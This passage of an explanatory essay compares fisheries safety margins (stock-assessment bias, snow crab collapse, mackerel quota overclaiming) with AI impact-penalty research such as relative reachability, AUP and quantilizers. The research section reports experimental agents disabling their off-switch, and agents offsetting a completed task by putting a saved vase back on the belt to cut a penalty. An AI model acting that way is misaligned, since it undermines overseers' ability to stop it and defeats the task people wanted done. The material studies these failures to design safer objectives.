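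Pacific halibut assessments show how large the missing errors can be. Ray Hilborn, a fisheries scientist at the University of Washington, told that council that the halibut commission has perhaps the best data in the world, yet had twice in 35 years found its assessments wrong by perhaps a factor of two (*Ray Hilborn presentation*, 2024). He was testifying for a sportfishing association about a rebuilding plan for another species. The halibut commission estimates spawning biomass at the start of 2026 at 75,300 tonnes, with a 95% interval of about 51,300 to 123,600 (IPHC, 2025). The interval implies a σ of about 0.22. If that described all the error, an estimate would be wrong by a factor of two about once in 500 assessments.

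*The reproducibility crisis meets stock assessment science* uses a simulation to show how review can push otherwise unbiased advice upwards when assessments that call for large catch cuts get extra scrutiny. In a made-up example, assessments are equally likely to be 20% too high or 20% too low. Reviewers accept all the high ones but send half of the low ones back for a fresh assessment, which again has an even chance of being high or low. High estimates then make up 62.5% of the final results, and the average is 5% too high, which is more than the whole buffer at P* = 0.45. In the paper's simulation, a plausible amount of uneven scrutiny could produce a bias about as large as the gap between commonly used buffers.

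The bias in this example can arise without anyone being dishonest. Checking a surprising and costly result is good practice, but people check welcome results less carefully, and this biases the estimates. A company that investigates only the months when its agent seems to have done a lot of damage would bias its harm estimates downwards in the same way.

### The Edgar study

Edgar's team looked for bias of this kind across 230 fisheries. They collected 986 assessments of 128 species or groups of species and picked out 756 estimates that had been current when managers used them. They compared each estimate with the newest assessment's figure for the same stock and year. To put stocks of different sizes on one scale, they divided each biomass by the stock's highest biomass in the same assessment.

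The old estimates of this ratio were on average 11.5% higher than those in the newest assessments. They were biased upward for two-thirds of the stocks and downward for one-third. The old biomass estimates alone were 9.8% too high, an error that almost exactly cancels the 8.7% cut at P* = 0.40. Some errors were very large, with 8.5% of the old estimates more than double the newest figure.

Errors of that size were more common than a bell curve predicts. The middle half of the old estimates lay between 0.90 and 1.32 times the newest figure. A bell curve on the log scale with that spread would put fewer than 2% of estimates above double the newest figure, less than a quarter of the share the study found. Part of the excess arises because some stocks are harder to assess than others, but a council that uses one σ for all its well-studied stocks also ignores those differences and would underestimate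 how often large errors occur.

The bias was worst for overfished stocks and occurred mostly in the final year of each assessment. As a result, a stock that was flat often seemed to be growing, which the team calls a "phantom recovery". GEOMAR, a German ocean research centre, points to North Sea sole, which seemed to recover in ICES advice in 2018 and again in 2021. In an article carried by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, Edgar gives the example of the jackass morwong of south-eastern Australia. In 2009 scientists put the stock at 22% of its original size. Five years later they revised that figure to 12%, because they now thought there had been fewer fish in 2009 and more to begin with.

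Some critics object to judging old stock assessments against the newest ones. In West Hawaii Today's *Counting all the fish in the sea may be even trickier than scientists thought* (2024), a reprint from the New York Times, Steven Cadrin of the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth calls the findings "invalid", partly because the newest assessment may be just as wrong as the old ones. Edgar's team had anticipated this, arguing that the newest assessment should be the most accurate on average because it has the most data. Random errors in the newest assessments also could not produce an average revision in one direction. Cadrin's point still leaves open whether the old assessments were too optimistic or the new ones are too pessimistic, and the northern cod estimates have moved both ways within two years.

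His objection has more force against the results for overfished stocks. Edgar's team sorted stocks by how depleted they look in the newest assessment. If that assessment is too low by chance, the stock is more likely to be classed as overfished, and its older assessments will look too high by comparison. Healthy stocks would show the opposite error, and the results fit this pattern. With 14 years of hindsight, the old estimates were about twice the newest ones for collapsed stocks and 0.81 times the newest ones for healthy stocks. The team got similar results when it classified stocks by their condition five years earlier, but the estimates of that condition came from the same kind of assessment, so the check only partly answers the objection.

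This matters for the paper's most striking claim, that 85% more stocks have collapsed than managers recognise. The correction raises the count from 13 to 24 of 230 stocks. That estimate depends on bias figures for individual stocks and assumes that the past pattern will continue for another ten years. The average of 11.5% is safer because it does not depend on how the team sorted the stocks.

Hilborn told the Times that many managers already look back at earlier estimates and correct for them. Some do, but Edgar's team found no sign that recent assessments were less biased than older ones. Boris Worm of Dalhousie University, who was not involved, thought the study broke new ground in revealing the assessments' optimism. Pew is sympathetic to the study and supports two of its authors as fellows, but its *Bias in Fisheries Models Could Be Driving Overfishing* (2025) acknowledges that scientists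 have not agreed on how common the bias is. The team's simplest suggestion, which would be useful whoever is right, is to show decision-makers the old assessments next to the new one so that they can see how much the estimates change.

### Managed and unmanaged stocks

The US government counts 50 stocks rebuilt between 2000 and the end of 2023. The buffers did not cause all of these recoveries. Lingcod, for example, had recovered before Congress passed the 2006 amendment, and many other rebuilding plans were already under way by then. The count also relies on the same kind of assessment that Edgar's team tested, so some of the recoveries may turn out to be smaller than estimated.

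The FAO's 2025 review classed 35.5% of stocks worldwide as overfished, up from about 10% in 1974. These figures are weak evidence of whether safety margins work, because many of those stocks have never had one. Hilborn estimates that about half of the world's stocks have no scientific assessment.

In 2020 Hilborn and colleagues compiled trends for assessed stocks, which supply about half of the world's reported marine catch. On average, those stocks were growing and near their target levels. In regions with less-developed management, fleets caught about three times as large a share of the fish, and stocks were about half as abundant as the assessed ones.

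An average bias of 11.5% is far too small to explain that difference. The part of management responsible is harder to identify, because countries that assess their fish also tend to police their fleets, pay for surveys and have other jobs for people who leave fishing. The comparison supports enforced catch limits but does not show that a buffer of 5% or 10% adds much.

### Snow crab in the Bering Sea

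A buffer protects against a wrong estimate of a stock, provided the stock keeps behaving as it did before. The snow crab stock in the eastern Bering Sea, off Alaska, changed unexpectedly. In 2018 the government's survey found enormous numbers of young crabs, and managers expected several good years. More than 10 billion crabs then disappeared, and by 2021 the population was at a record low.

Federal scientists had set an acceptable catch below the overfishing limit, and Alaska, which sets the quota, had kept it below the acceptable catch. The quota was 34 million pounds for the 2019/20 season and 45 million for 2020/21. It then dropped to 5.6 million, and in October 2022 the state closed the fishery for the first time. The fishery reopened two years later with a quota of about 4.7 million pounds, roughly a tenth of the 2020/21 level.

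In a 2023 paper in *Science*, a team led by the government scientist Cody Szuwalski linked the collapse to a marine heatwave in 2018 and 2019. Crabs need more food in warm water, and these were unusually numerous and crowded into a smaller area. The survivors' poor body condition suggests that many of the others starved. The evidence is indirect because nobody observed the billions of deaths. Fishing is unlikely to have been the main cause, because crews may land only males and many of the missing crabs were too small to catch.

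*Abrupt declines in fish productivity often precede stock collapses in marine fisheries* examines many stocks, measuring each one's productivity in a year as the change in its biomass plus the catch. If a stock fell from 500,000 to 350,000 tonnes in a year while boats caught 20,000, its productivity was −130,000 tonnes, so it would have shrunk even without fishing. ICES's *Introduction to the advice on fishing opportunities* treats MSY reference points as valid for at most five to ten years because ecosystems change, but the crabs disappeared in about three.

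A wider margin would have saved few of the snow crabs, but faster measurement might have helped managers respond. The pandemic forced the government to cancel its 2020 survey, and Alaska raised the quota by about a third that autumn, using data from before the worst of the decline was visible. If the quota had shrunk automatically after a missed survey, as the whale limit eventually does, crews would have caught fewer of the remaining large males. That would not have prevented the collapse, but it might have left more adults to breed afterwards.

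### What caution costs

A small buffer reduces the catch most at the start. If managers of the stock in the worked example cut the fishing rate to 8.7% below the MSY rate, the catch falls from 100,000 tonnes to 91,300 in the first year. The extra fish left in the sea then grow and breed, and the catch climbs back towards 99,200 tonnes a year. The long-run loss is 0.087², or 0.8%, by the rule that an error of e reduces the yield by a fraction e².

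A larger margin can also mean giving up little catch. Winker and colleagues found that fishing at around 60% of the MSY rate would reduce long-term yield by less than 5%, whereas the Schaefer model gives a loss of 16%. Their figure is probably lower partly because they used models that follow fish by age, in which a fish that escapes the net this year is heavier next year. In the Schaefer model, the stock also settles at 700,000 tonnes instead of 500,000, so each boat-day catches 40% more fish and owners spend less on fuel per tonne.

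These averages don't show how the losses are distributed. A crew member with a mortgage loses income in the first year, when the cut is largest, and may have left fishing by the time the stock has grown. A fleet that needs 40% fewer boat-days also needs fewer people, even if it catches more per day. The stock may also not have needed the protection. With 14 years of hindsight, Edgar's team found that old assessments had underestimated healthy stocks by about 19%. Adding an 8.7% buffer to that error would hold the catch 26% below the true overfishing limit.

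Closing a fishery for one season loses as much catch as an 8.7% cut does over eleven years, or over about 130 years if the cut lowers long-run catch by only 0.8%. By that measure, a buffer would not have to prevent many closures to make up for the catch it gives up. But it helps only if overfishing is what threatens to close the fishery, so it would have done little for the snow crab fleet.

A safety margin reduces a fishery's long-run catch only slightly because the fish that boats leave behind grow and reproduce. An agent's unused budget does not grow, so if a margin stops the parts-buying agent from placing a useful order this month, the manufacturer loses the value of that order and gets no larger budget next month. The margin may still be worth having, but the manufacturer would keep losing as much each year as it did in the first.

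## Northeast Atlantic mackerel: national quotas that exceed the total

A safety margin protects a stock only if it applies to everything the fleets catch. Although scientists assess north-east Atlantic mackerel every year and each country polices its own quota, catches have exceeded the scientific advice by 39% on average since 2010, according to ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025). Each government sets its own quota, and together the quotas exceed the advised total.

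Mackerel spawn off western Europe and swim north in summer to feed. They pass through the waters of six "coastal states" (the EU, the UK, Norway, the Faroe Islands, Iceland and Greenland) and through international waters where Russia fishes.

### A stock that moved

Iceland landed 363 tonnes of mackerel in 2005. The summer migration then spread north and west, and in 2008 Iceland landed 112,286 tonnes. Northern waters, from the Norwegian Sea to Greenland, supplied a tenth of the total catch in 2006 and almost half in 2014. Scientists have suggested warmer water, a larger stock and a search for food as reasons for the spread.

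Until 2009, the EU, Norway and the Faroes had agreed a total and divided it, with no share for Iceland as a coastal state. That year, Norway and the Faroes declared an extra quota outside the agreed total, and Iceland set one too. Since 2010 the parties have had no common quota. The Faroese catch grew from 14,000 tonnes in 2009 to 122,000 in 2011.

The EU, Norway and the Faroes made a new deal in 2014, again without Iceland. It lapsed at the end of 2020, as the UK left the EU's fisheries policy, and Norway and the Faroes then claimed larger shares. ICES's figures show the result, in thousands of tonnes:

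| Year | Advised catch | Sum of quotas | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 349–456 | 458 (without Iceland's) | 635 |
| 2010 | 527–572 | 885 | 877 |
| 2014 | 927–1,011 | 1,392 | 1,402 |
| 2018 | 551 | 998 | 1,024 |
| 2020 | 922 | 1,091 | 1,032 |
| 2022 | 795 | 1,188 | 1,047 |
| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 898 |
| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 755 (forecast) |

The fleets' combined catch has been below the sum of their quotas every year since 2019. In 2022 they left 12% of the quotas uncaught but still caught 32% more than the advised amount.

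The spawning stock grew until about the middle of the 2010s and then shrank. ICES estimates it at 2.9 million tonnes in 2000 and 2.7 million in 2025, the latter below the limit reference point of 3.07 million. The stock was growing during the first years of excess catches, so ignoring the advice seemed harmless. The assessors off Newfoundland had needed years to find their error, but here ICES published the advice and the catch side by side every year, and governments knew they were exceeding the advice.

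### Competing claims to a fair share

Countries with long-established mackerel fleets argue that quotas should follow historical catch. Their ports and factories depend on the fish, and they think a newcomer should not gain at the expense of those who built the fishery. Iceland and other northern countries argue that quotas should reflect where the fish now live. Mackerel fatten in their waters every summer on food that other local stocks could use, and a division based on old catches gives these countries nothing in return.

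Both principles are reasonable, and each produces shares that add up to 100%. The trouble starts when each party chooses the principle that favours it, as in this invented case:

| Party | Share by past catch | Share by location | Share it claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 130% |

Every party can defend its claim in good faith, and the fleets will still catch 30% too much.

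Even if countries agreed to divide the quota by where the fish are, they would still have to decide which months count and whether spawning grounds matter more than feeding grounds. Catch records are a poor guide to where the fish are. In 2021 the catch from the North Sea and nearby waters halved, while the catch further north and west rose by 86%. The fish had probably not moved that far in a year, but Norwegian boats had lost access to British waters after Brexit and were fishing elsewhere.

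### Why each party gains by claiming more

Suppose instead that three parties agree on shares of 30,000 tonnes each. Any party can claim an extra 10,000 tonnes this year. Each extra 10,000 tonnes reduces future catches by 15,000 tonnes, because those fish would have grown and spawned. The three parties share that loss equally. The table shows each party's gain or loss in tonnes over the whole period.

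| Parties claiming extra | Each party that claims | Each party that does not | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +5,000 | −5,000 | −5,000 |
| 2 | 0 | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| 3 | −5,000 | – | −15,000 |

A party ends up 5,000 tonnes better off by claiming more, whatever the others do, but if all three claim more, each ends up 5,000 tonnes worse off. Only a party that bore more than two-thirds of the future loss would have a selfish reason not to claim more.

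Better policing of each fleet would not help, since no fleet in the example exceeds its quota. *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026) reports that the UK will require electronic monitoring on mackerel boats in its waters from 2027. That should make the catch figures more reliable, but it won't reduce the sum of the quotas. Several AI agents can likewise exceed a common limit while each stays within its own budget.

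A large quota can also help a country negotiate a larger share later. In 2005 Iceland took less than 0.1% of the catch and the Faroes about 2%. A December 2025 deal with Norway and the UK gave them coastal-state shares of 12.5% and 13.35%. The fish had moved, so they may have deserved larger shares anyway, but the outcome gives other countries little reason to keep their quotas low while they negotiate.

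### How much of the decline was due to fishing

The strongest argument that natural causes contributed to the decline concerns the supply of young fish. ICES describes the stock's productivity as low, and forecast a 39% chance that the stock would still be below its limit in 2027 even if nobody fished in 2026. But productivity is low mainly compared with the boom years. The forecast assumes about 4.7 billion two-year-olds a year, more than ICES estimates for any year from 1998 to 2000. The boom therefore probably depended on unusually large year-classes, and some of the later decline would have happened even with lower catches.

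Fishing made it worse. ICES put fishing mortality in 2025 at 0.29, about half as much again as the MSY rate of 0.191. Between 2018 and 2025 the fleets caught about 1.7 million tonnes more than ICES advised, and at the end of that period the stock was about 330,000 tonnes short of its limit. Even if two-thirds of the extra fish would have died of other causes by then, the survivors would have more than closed the gap. (The real difference would have been smaller, because scientists would have advised larger catches from a larger stock.)

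Some of the change came from the assessment. In 2025 scientists revised their assumptions about natural mortality, which raised both the estimated stock and its reference points. ICES lists the revised view of the stock among its reasons for cutting the advice by 70%. *PelAC MIRIA Statement 2026* (2026), from the Pelagic Advisory Council, which represents the fishing industry and other interest groups, objects that the group drafting the advice based its forecast on young-fish numbers from 2017 onwards, when the expert group had used numbers from 2014 onwards. The starting year matters because fish whose numbers ICES had to assume made up more than 40% of the spawning stock it forecast for 2027.

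### The quotas for 2026

ICES advised catching no more than 174,357 tonnes in 2026, down from 576,958. In November 2025 the EU asked the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), which regulates fishing in the region's international waters, to adopt that figure. Most members refused, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Looming mackerel crisis in north east Atlantic*.

A month later Norway, the UK, Iceland and the Faroes agreed on a total of 299,010 tonnes, which the UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) calls an interim measure. That was 71% above the advice. The figure appears in ICES's table of alternatives as the catch that the usual rule would give without the extra cut for a stock below its limit. ICES estimated a 57% chance that the stock would still be below the limit in 2027 with that catch, compared with 50% with the advised catch. A government worried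 about jobs could defend accepting the added risk in return for the larger catch.

National quotas still exceeded the total. The four parties gave themselves 79.45% of it, leaving 20.55% for the EU, Greenland and Russia, which together had taken 29% of the catch in 2024. The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026) reports that Russia set its own quota at 67,548 tonnes, nearly five times its quota in 2004.

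| Party | Share of the 299,010 tonnes | Quota (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 30.55% | 91,300 |
| Norway | 26.40% | 78,900 |
| Faroe Islands | 12.00% | 35,900 |
| Iceland | 10.50% | 31,400 |
| Russia | 22.6% | 67,500 |
| Total, without the EU and Greenland | 102% | 305,100 |

These five quotas exceeded the total even without counting any catch by the EU or Greenland. *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), from Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, puts the expected catch for 2026 at about 400,000 tonnes. That is a third more than the four parties' total and more than twice the advised catch, but only about half the 2025 catch.

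NEAFC then capped Russian catches in international waters at 1,495 tonnes, or 0.5% of the total, from 28 August 2026. It also barred other members from refuelling boats that carry more or taking fish from them at sea. The EU, the UK and Iceland have closed their ports to such boats, according to Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026). Russia used to take about 90% of its mackerel in the waters NEAFC regulates, so the cap could remove a large part of the excess if Russian boats depend on those ports and on refuelling and unloading at sea. The cap does not settle how the coastal states divide the catch among themselves.

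### Advice and negotiations for 2027

On 30 September 2026 ICES advised a catch of up to 352,938 tonnes for 2027. *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) reported an increase from the previous advice, while *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported an 11% cut, apparently from the expected catch. Both are correct because the fleets had taken far more than ICES advised for 2026.

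Most of the jump in the advice came from the change of rule. ICES now estimates the stock at 3.2 million tonnes, 17% more than a year earlier and just above the limit, so the extra cut no longer applies. The new advice is only 18% higher than the 299,010 tonnes that the usual rule had given for 2026.

Ian Gatt, who chairs a group representing Scottish mackerel catchers and processors, told Strong that the improvement vindicated the 2026 total. ICES's forecasts suggest otherwise. They implied a 2026 spawning stock of about 2.7 million tonnes with a catch of about 400,000 tonnes, and halving the catch accounted for only about 70,000 tonnes of that stock. The other half a million tonnes must have come from more young fish than expected or from a revised estimate. Are Salthaug, the Norwegian institute's mackerel scientist, attributes the improvement to both the smaller catch and the arrival of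 young fish. He also warns that the stock has a 33% chance of falling below its limit in 2028 even if the fleets follow the new advice.

The parties had still not agreed on shares in November, when the head of Russia's delegation to NEAFC blamed other members' refusal to coordinate and urged everyone to keep to the recommended catch (Sedova, 2026, *Российская делегация участвует в сессии международной комиссии по рыболовству в Северо-восточной Атлантике*). The four-party deal runs until at least the end of 2028. If the four adopt the advised total for 2027, their shares will leave about 72,500 tonnes for everyone else, only 5,000 more than Russia claimed for itself in 2026.

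European supermarkets are also demanding a lasting solution for mackerel and herring (Sturgeon, 2026, *Retailers Warn Europe's Fishing Industry to Stop Overfishing*).

The four parties have asked ICES to test a harvest control rule by simulation, as the whaling scientists did. Their request includes runs in which catches are always 10%, 20% or 30% above the advice. This is an improvement on the whale trials, which assumed full compliance, but the mackerel fleets' actual catches have averaged 39% above the advice, more than in any of those runs.

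### Barents Sea cod

Norway and Russia have jointly set a total for Barents Sea cod since the 1970s. In October 2026 they agreed on 325,000 tonnes for 2027, up 14% (Сухоруков, 2026, *Россия и Норвегия согласовали параметры рыбного промысла на 2027 год*), despite conflicts over access to fishing grounds and ports (Nilsen, 2026, *Norway and Russia agree to increase cod and haddock quotas*). A joint total does not guarantee plenty of fish; this was the first increase in six years (Bye, 2026, *Norway and Russia Have Reached a Fisheries Agreement for 2027*).

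Scientists from both countries prepare the advice together, so neither government can easily dismiss it as the other side's work. The two countries also take roughly equal shares, and if one broke the agreement, the other would know whom to blame. Having only two parties reduces the temptation to overclaim but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example, a party that bears half of the future loss still gains 2,500 tonnes by claiming an extra 10,000.

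The most important difference may be that the cod have stayed mainly in the same two countries' waters. The mackerel agreement lasted too, until the fish moved and another country gained a claim to them. If warming pushed most of the cod into one country's waters, an equal split could become just as hard to defend.

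## Penalties for side effects in an agent's objective

In all of the fisheries cases, the limit came from outside, and the fleets had reasons to press against it. Some AI researchers have tried to remove that conflict by building the limit into what the agent is trying to achieve. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that comes from the designer's formula, so a designer who wants small side effects can subtract something for them. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write most such proposals in one form:

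total reward = task reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)

- The baseline is the state of the world that the designer compares with the actual one, such as the world in which the agent did nothing.
- d is the deviation, a measure of how far apart the two states are.
- λ (lambda) is the amount of task reward that the agent loses for each unit of deviation.

### A price on impact

λ works as a price, like a tax on each tonne of fish landed, whereas an impact budget works like a quota. Suppose the parts-buying agent can place any of four orders this month:

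| Order | Benefit | Estimated harm | Benefit per dollar of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30,000 | $5,000 | 6 |
| B | $24,000 | $8,000 | 3 |
| C | $14,000 | $7,000 | 2 |
| D | $9,000 | $9,000 | 1 |

Under a cap of $20,000 in harm, the agent does best by placing orders A, B and C, which use up the cap exactly. If the manufacturer drops the cap and sets λ at 1.6, the agent places every order that brings in more than $1.60 per dollar of harm, which again means A, B and C. With the right λ, an agent without a cap chooses the same amount of harm that a cap would have allowed, which is what Lindner and colleagues mean when they describe λ as the Lagrange multiplier of an implied constraint.

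The two rules lead to different amounts of harm when benefits change. If every order becomes twice as valuable, the agent facing the price adds order D and does $29,000 of harm, while the capped agent stays at $20,000. If every order loses half its value, the agent facing the price places only A and does $5,000 of harm, while the capped agent still does $20,000. So a price prevents harm that brings little benefit, but it doesn't limit total harm.

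Some designers want large rewards to be able to outweigh the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that has to make an omelette. A strict rule against irreversible changes would forbid breaking the eggs, whatever the reward. A penalty lets the agent break the eggs when the reward for the omelette is large enough, but still discourages it from smashing a vase to save a few steps.

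### Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) proposed an early version of the idea in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They were worried about very powerful systems with simple goals, such as a spam filter that stops spam by shutting down the internet. Their objective was U = u − μR, where u is the task, R is the penalty for impact and μ plays the role of λ. They also wanted u to have an upper bound, so that no task could justify an enormous impact.

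The baseline is the world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. The AI describes possible futures using a huge number of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, and estimates how likely those futures are in the baseline world and in the actual one. The penalty, R, is the largest difference between the two sets of probabilities. The hope is that nobody could take over the world without changing some of these variables.

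Choosing μ, the weight on the penalty, is hard. A designer can start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might change nothing and the next might take the AI straight past the safe range. There may be no safe range, because even the news that the AI had done something could change economic policy or the future of AI research. One of their remedies is to exempt the AI's written answer from the penalty, which makes the AI useful again but leaves the answer as dangerous as before.

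### Two measures of lost options

Krakovna and colleagues made the idea concrete enough to program. They define the reachability R(x; y) as a number between 0 and 1 that shows how easily an agent in state x can get to state y. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and smaller the more steps the trip takes. Their deviation measure, relative reachability, is

d(x; b) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0),

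where x is the actual state, b is the baseline state and the sum runs over all N possible states s. It gives the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline.

A room with three vases, each either intact or broken, has eight possible states. If the number of steps doesn't matter, an agent in the untouched room can reach all eight. Breaking one vase puts four states out of reach, a deviation of 4/8 = 0.5, and breaking all three puts seven out of reach, a deviation of 7/8 = 0.875. An older measure, based only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline, gives the maximum of 1 in both cases. Relative reachability improves on this by distinguishing the two cases, but in this room each broken vase adds only half as much to the deviation as the one before.

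Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with goals. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task, and Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise any change in how well it could pursue them:

total reward = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

- R(s, a) is now the task reward for taking action a in state s.
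- Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could still collect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a, if it then did its best at that goal.
- ∅ is the action of doing nothing.

If doing nothing leaves two auxiliary goals worth 10 each, and an action changes them to 7 and 12, the penalty is λ × (3 + 2)/20, or a quarter of λ. The penalty counts the gain of 2 as well as the loss of 3 because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalize this.

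### A vase on a conveyor belt

Both measures need a baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues use a conveyor belt to show what goes wrong with each choice of baseline. A vase on the belt breaks when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose that the episode lasts 20 steps, that an untouched vase breaks at step 4, and that the agent loses a point for every step in which the vase is broken in the actual world and intact in the baseline, or the reverse. The agent can lift the vase off at step 1. If it puts the vase back at step 2, the vase breaks at step 6.

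| Baseline | Do nothing | Save the vase | Save it, then put it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | −17 | 50 | 35 |
| Inaction | 0 | 33 | 48 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 49 | 48 |

The starting-state baseline compares the world with its starting state, when the vase was intact. The agent saves the vase and leaves it alone, as it should. But it loses 17 points if it does nothing, so it would have stopped the vase from breaking even if nobody had asked. In another test, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, and an agent with this baseline takes the dish away because eating the sushi would change the world from its starting state.

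The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start. In that world the vase breaks at step 4, so a saved vase counts as a deviation for the remaining 17 steps. The agent scores highest by collecting its 50 points and then putting the vase back on the belt. Researchers call this offsetting, and it undoes the whole benefit of the task.

The stepwise inaction baseline, which AUP uses, is what would happen if the agent did nothing at the current step. The program has to look ahead when it compares the agent's action with this baseline. Otherwise, an agent that put a vase on the belt would receive no penalty, because by the time the vase broke, it would be broken in both the actual outcome and the baseline. In the table, the agent is penalized one point for each action that changes whether the vase breaks, so it lifts the vase off the belt and stops.

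This baseline has faults too. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in a wind that will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty, so it has no reason to close it. The inaction baseline would give it a reason, but would also encourage it to undo its useful work. Lindner and colleagues consider the problem unsolved and suggest using a causal model to separate the effects of completing the task from the effects of the steps taken to complete it.

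Doing nothing can also be the most dangerous option. If an agent driving a car stops steering, the car crashes, and almost anything else the agent could do looks harmless compared with a crash. Similarly, if a factory has come to rely on an agent to buy its parts, the production line stops when the agent does nothing.

### Damage in small steps

If the baseline resets at every step, all earlier damage counts as normal, much as the same stock of northern cod looked healthier as its limit fell. Suppose each of 100 orders earns the agent 2 points but drives away one of the manufacturer's 100 suppliers. Each lost supplier counts as one point of deviation, and λ = 1.

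Under the stepwise baseline, each order brings a net gain of one point, so the agent places all 100 and no suppliers are left. The penalties total 100 points, but the penalty for losing the hundredth supplier is no larger than for losing the first. Under the inaction baseline, the agent loses points for a lost supplier at the step when the loss occurs and at every later step. Losing one on the first order would bring 100 points in penalties, so the agent places only the last order and loses one supplier.

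The division in the AUP formula helps somewhat because it measures each loss as a share of what remains, as a fixed fishing rate does. If the agent's ability to pursue its auxiliary goals is proportional to the number of suppliers, and λ is 100, the penalty for losing the first supplier is 1 point, and it rises to 2 points per supplier when 50 are left. The agent stops there, with half the suppliers gone.

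Side-effect penalties miss some slow damage entirely. If each order makes suppliers slightly less willing to deal with the company, but the measure records only whether a supplier has been lost, the agent is not penalized until one leaves, and then it is penalized only for the last order. A monthly cap on harm would miss this gradual damage too, but it would at least keep a running total of measured damage.

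### Gridworlds and SafeLife

The first experiments used gridworlds, small grids on which an agent moves one square at a time. Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five of them, each with one tempting mistake. They gave the agent 30 random auxiliary goals and set λ to 0.67.

| Agent | Pushes crate into corner | Bumps into person | Disables off-switch | Puts vase back on belt | Blocks a pallet meant for someone |
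|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, inaction baseline | no | no | no | yes | no |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | no | no | no | no | no |

The agent in the last row planned ahead with a perfect model of its world. A version that learned without a model still disabled the off-switch. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached its goal, because doing so ended the episode and every auxiliary goal, which brought a penalty of λ and a reward of 1.

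Krakovna and colleagues also found that an agent using the stepwise baseline avoided both the sushi and the vase mistakes. But they chose the penalty size for each test by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. A designer with such a measure would not need a penalty, so the result shows that a good penalty size exists for these tests but gives little guidance on finding one elsewhere.

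*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, move and die by simple rules. It said that these penalties needed more research before use in large, changing worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later reported some success. The agent earned reward for building or removing patterns, and the researchers scored side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells that its reward ignored. It had a single auxiliary goal, derived by a neural network from random exploration. The table compares this agent with one trained the same way without a penalty.

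| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells keep appearing | 39% | 111% |

The last row matters most because the world in that task changed by itself. With a cruder penalty for any difference from the starting state, the agent usually earned no reward there. In two of the three static tasks, that penalty prevented more side effects than AUP, though this also reduced reward. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels used for training, and side effects tended to increase as the number of levels grew. The useful range of λ was narrow. At 0.5, five times the usual setting, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

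### Quantilizers

A designer can limit how hard the agent searches for the best action, rather than measure the agent's impact. Jessica Taylor proposed this at MIRI, an AI safety research institute. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and whose objective doesn't penalize causing a crash. The highest-scoring action may be one that no sensible trader would take.

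A quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the orders that experienced buyers have placed in similar situations. It ranks the actions by how useful they look and picks one at random from the top fraction q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it.

The guarantee holds because the quantilizer keeps only a fraction q of the buyer's distribution over actions and scales it up by 1/q. If the buyer would choose an action with probability p, the quantilizer therefore chooses it with probability at most p/q. As long as costs are never negative, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the buyer's.

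With q = 0.01, the agent picks from the top 1% and the multiplier is 100. Suppose one in 100,000 of a human buyer's orders is a disaster costing $1 million, which makes the average cost of disasters $10 per order. The quantilizer's average is then at most $1,000 per order, and at most one in 1,000 of its orders is a disaster. It reaches these limits only if every disaster ranks in the top 1%. In that case, an agent that always took the top-ranked order could choose a disaster every time.

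The bound is useless if the trusted distribution is not safe enough. If human buyers make a disastrous order once in 100, a multiplier of 100 allows every order to be a disaster. The bound also weakens over a long task. A thousand orders, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, lead to one disaster on average. If two orders are harmful only in combination and the agent picks each one separately, the multiplier for the pair is 100 × 100 = 10,000. The designer could keep the multiplier at 100 by applying the method to whole monthly plans, but would then need a trusted distribution of monthly plans.

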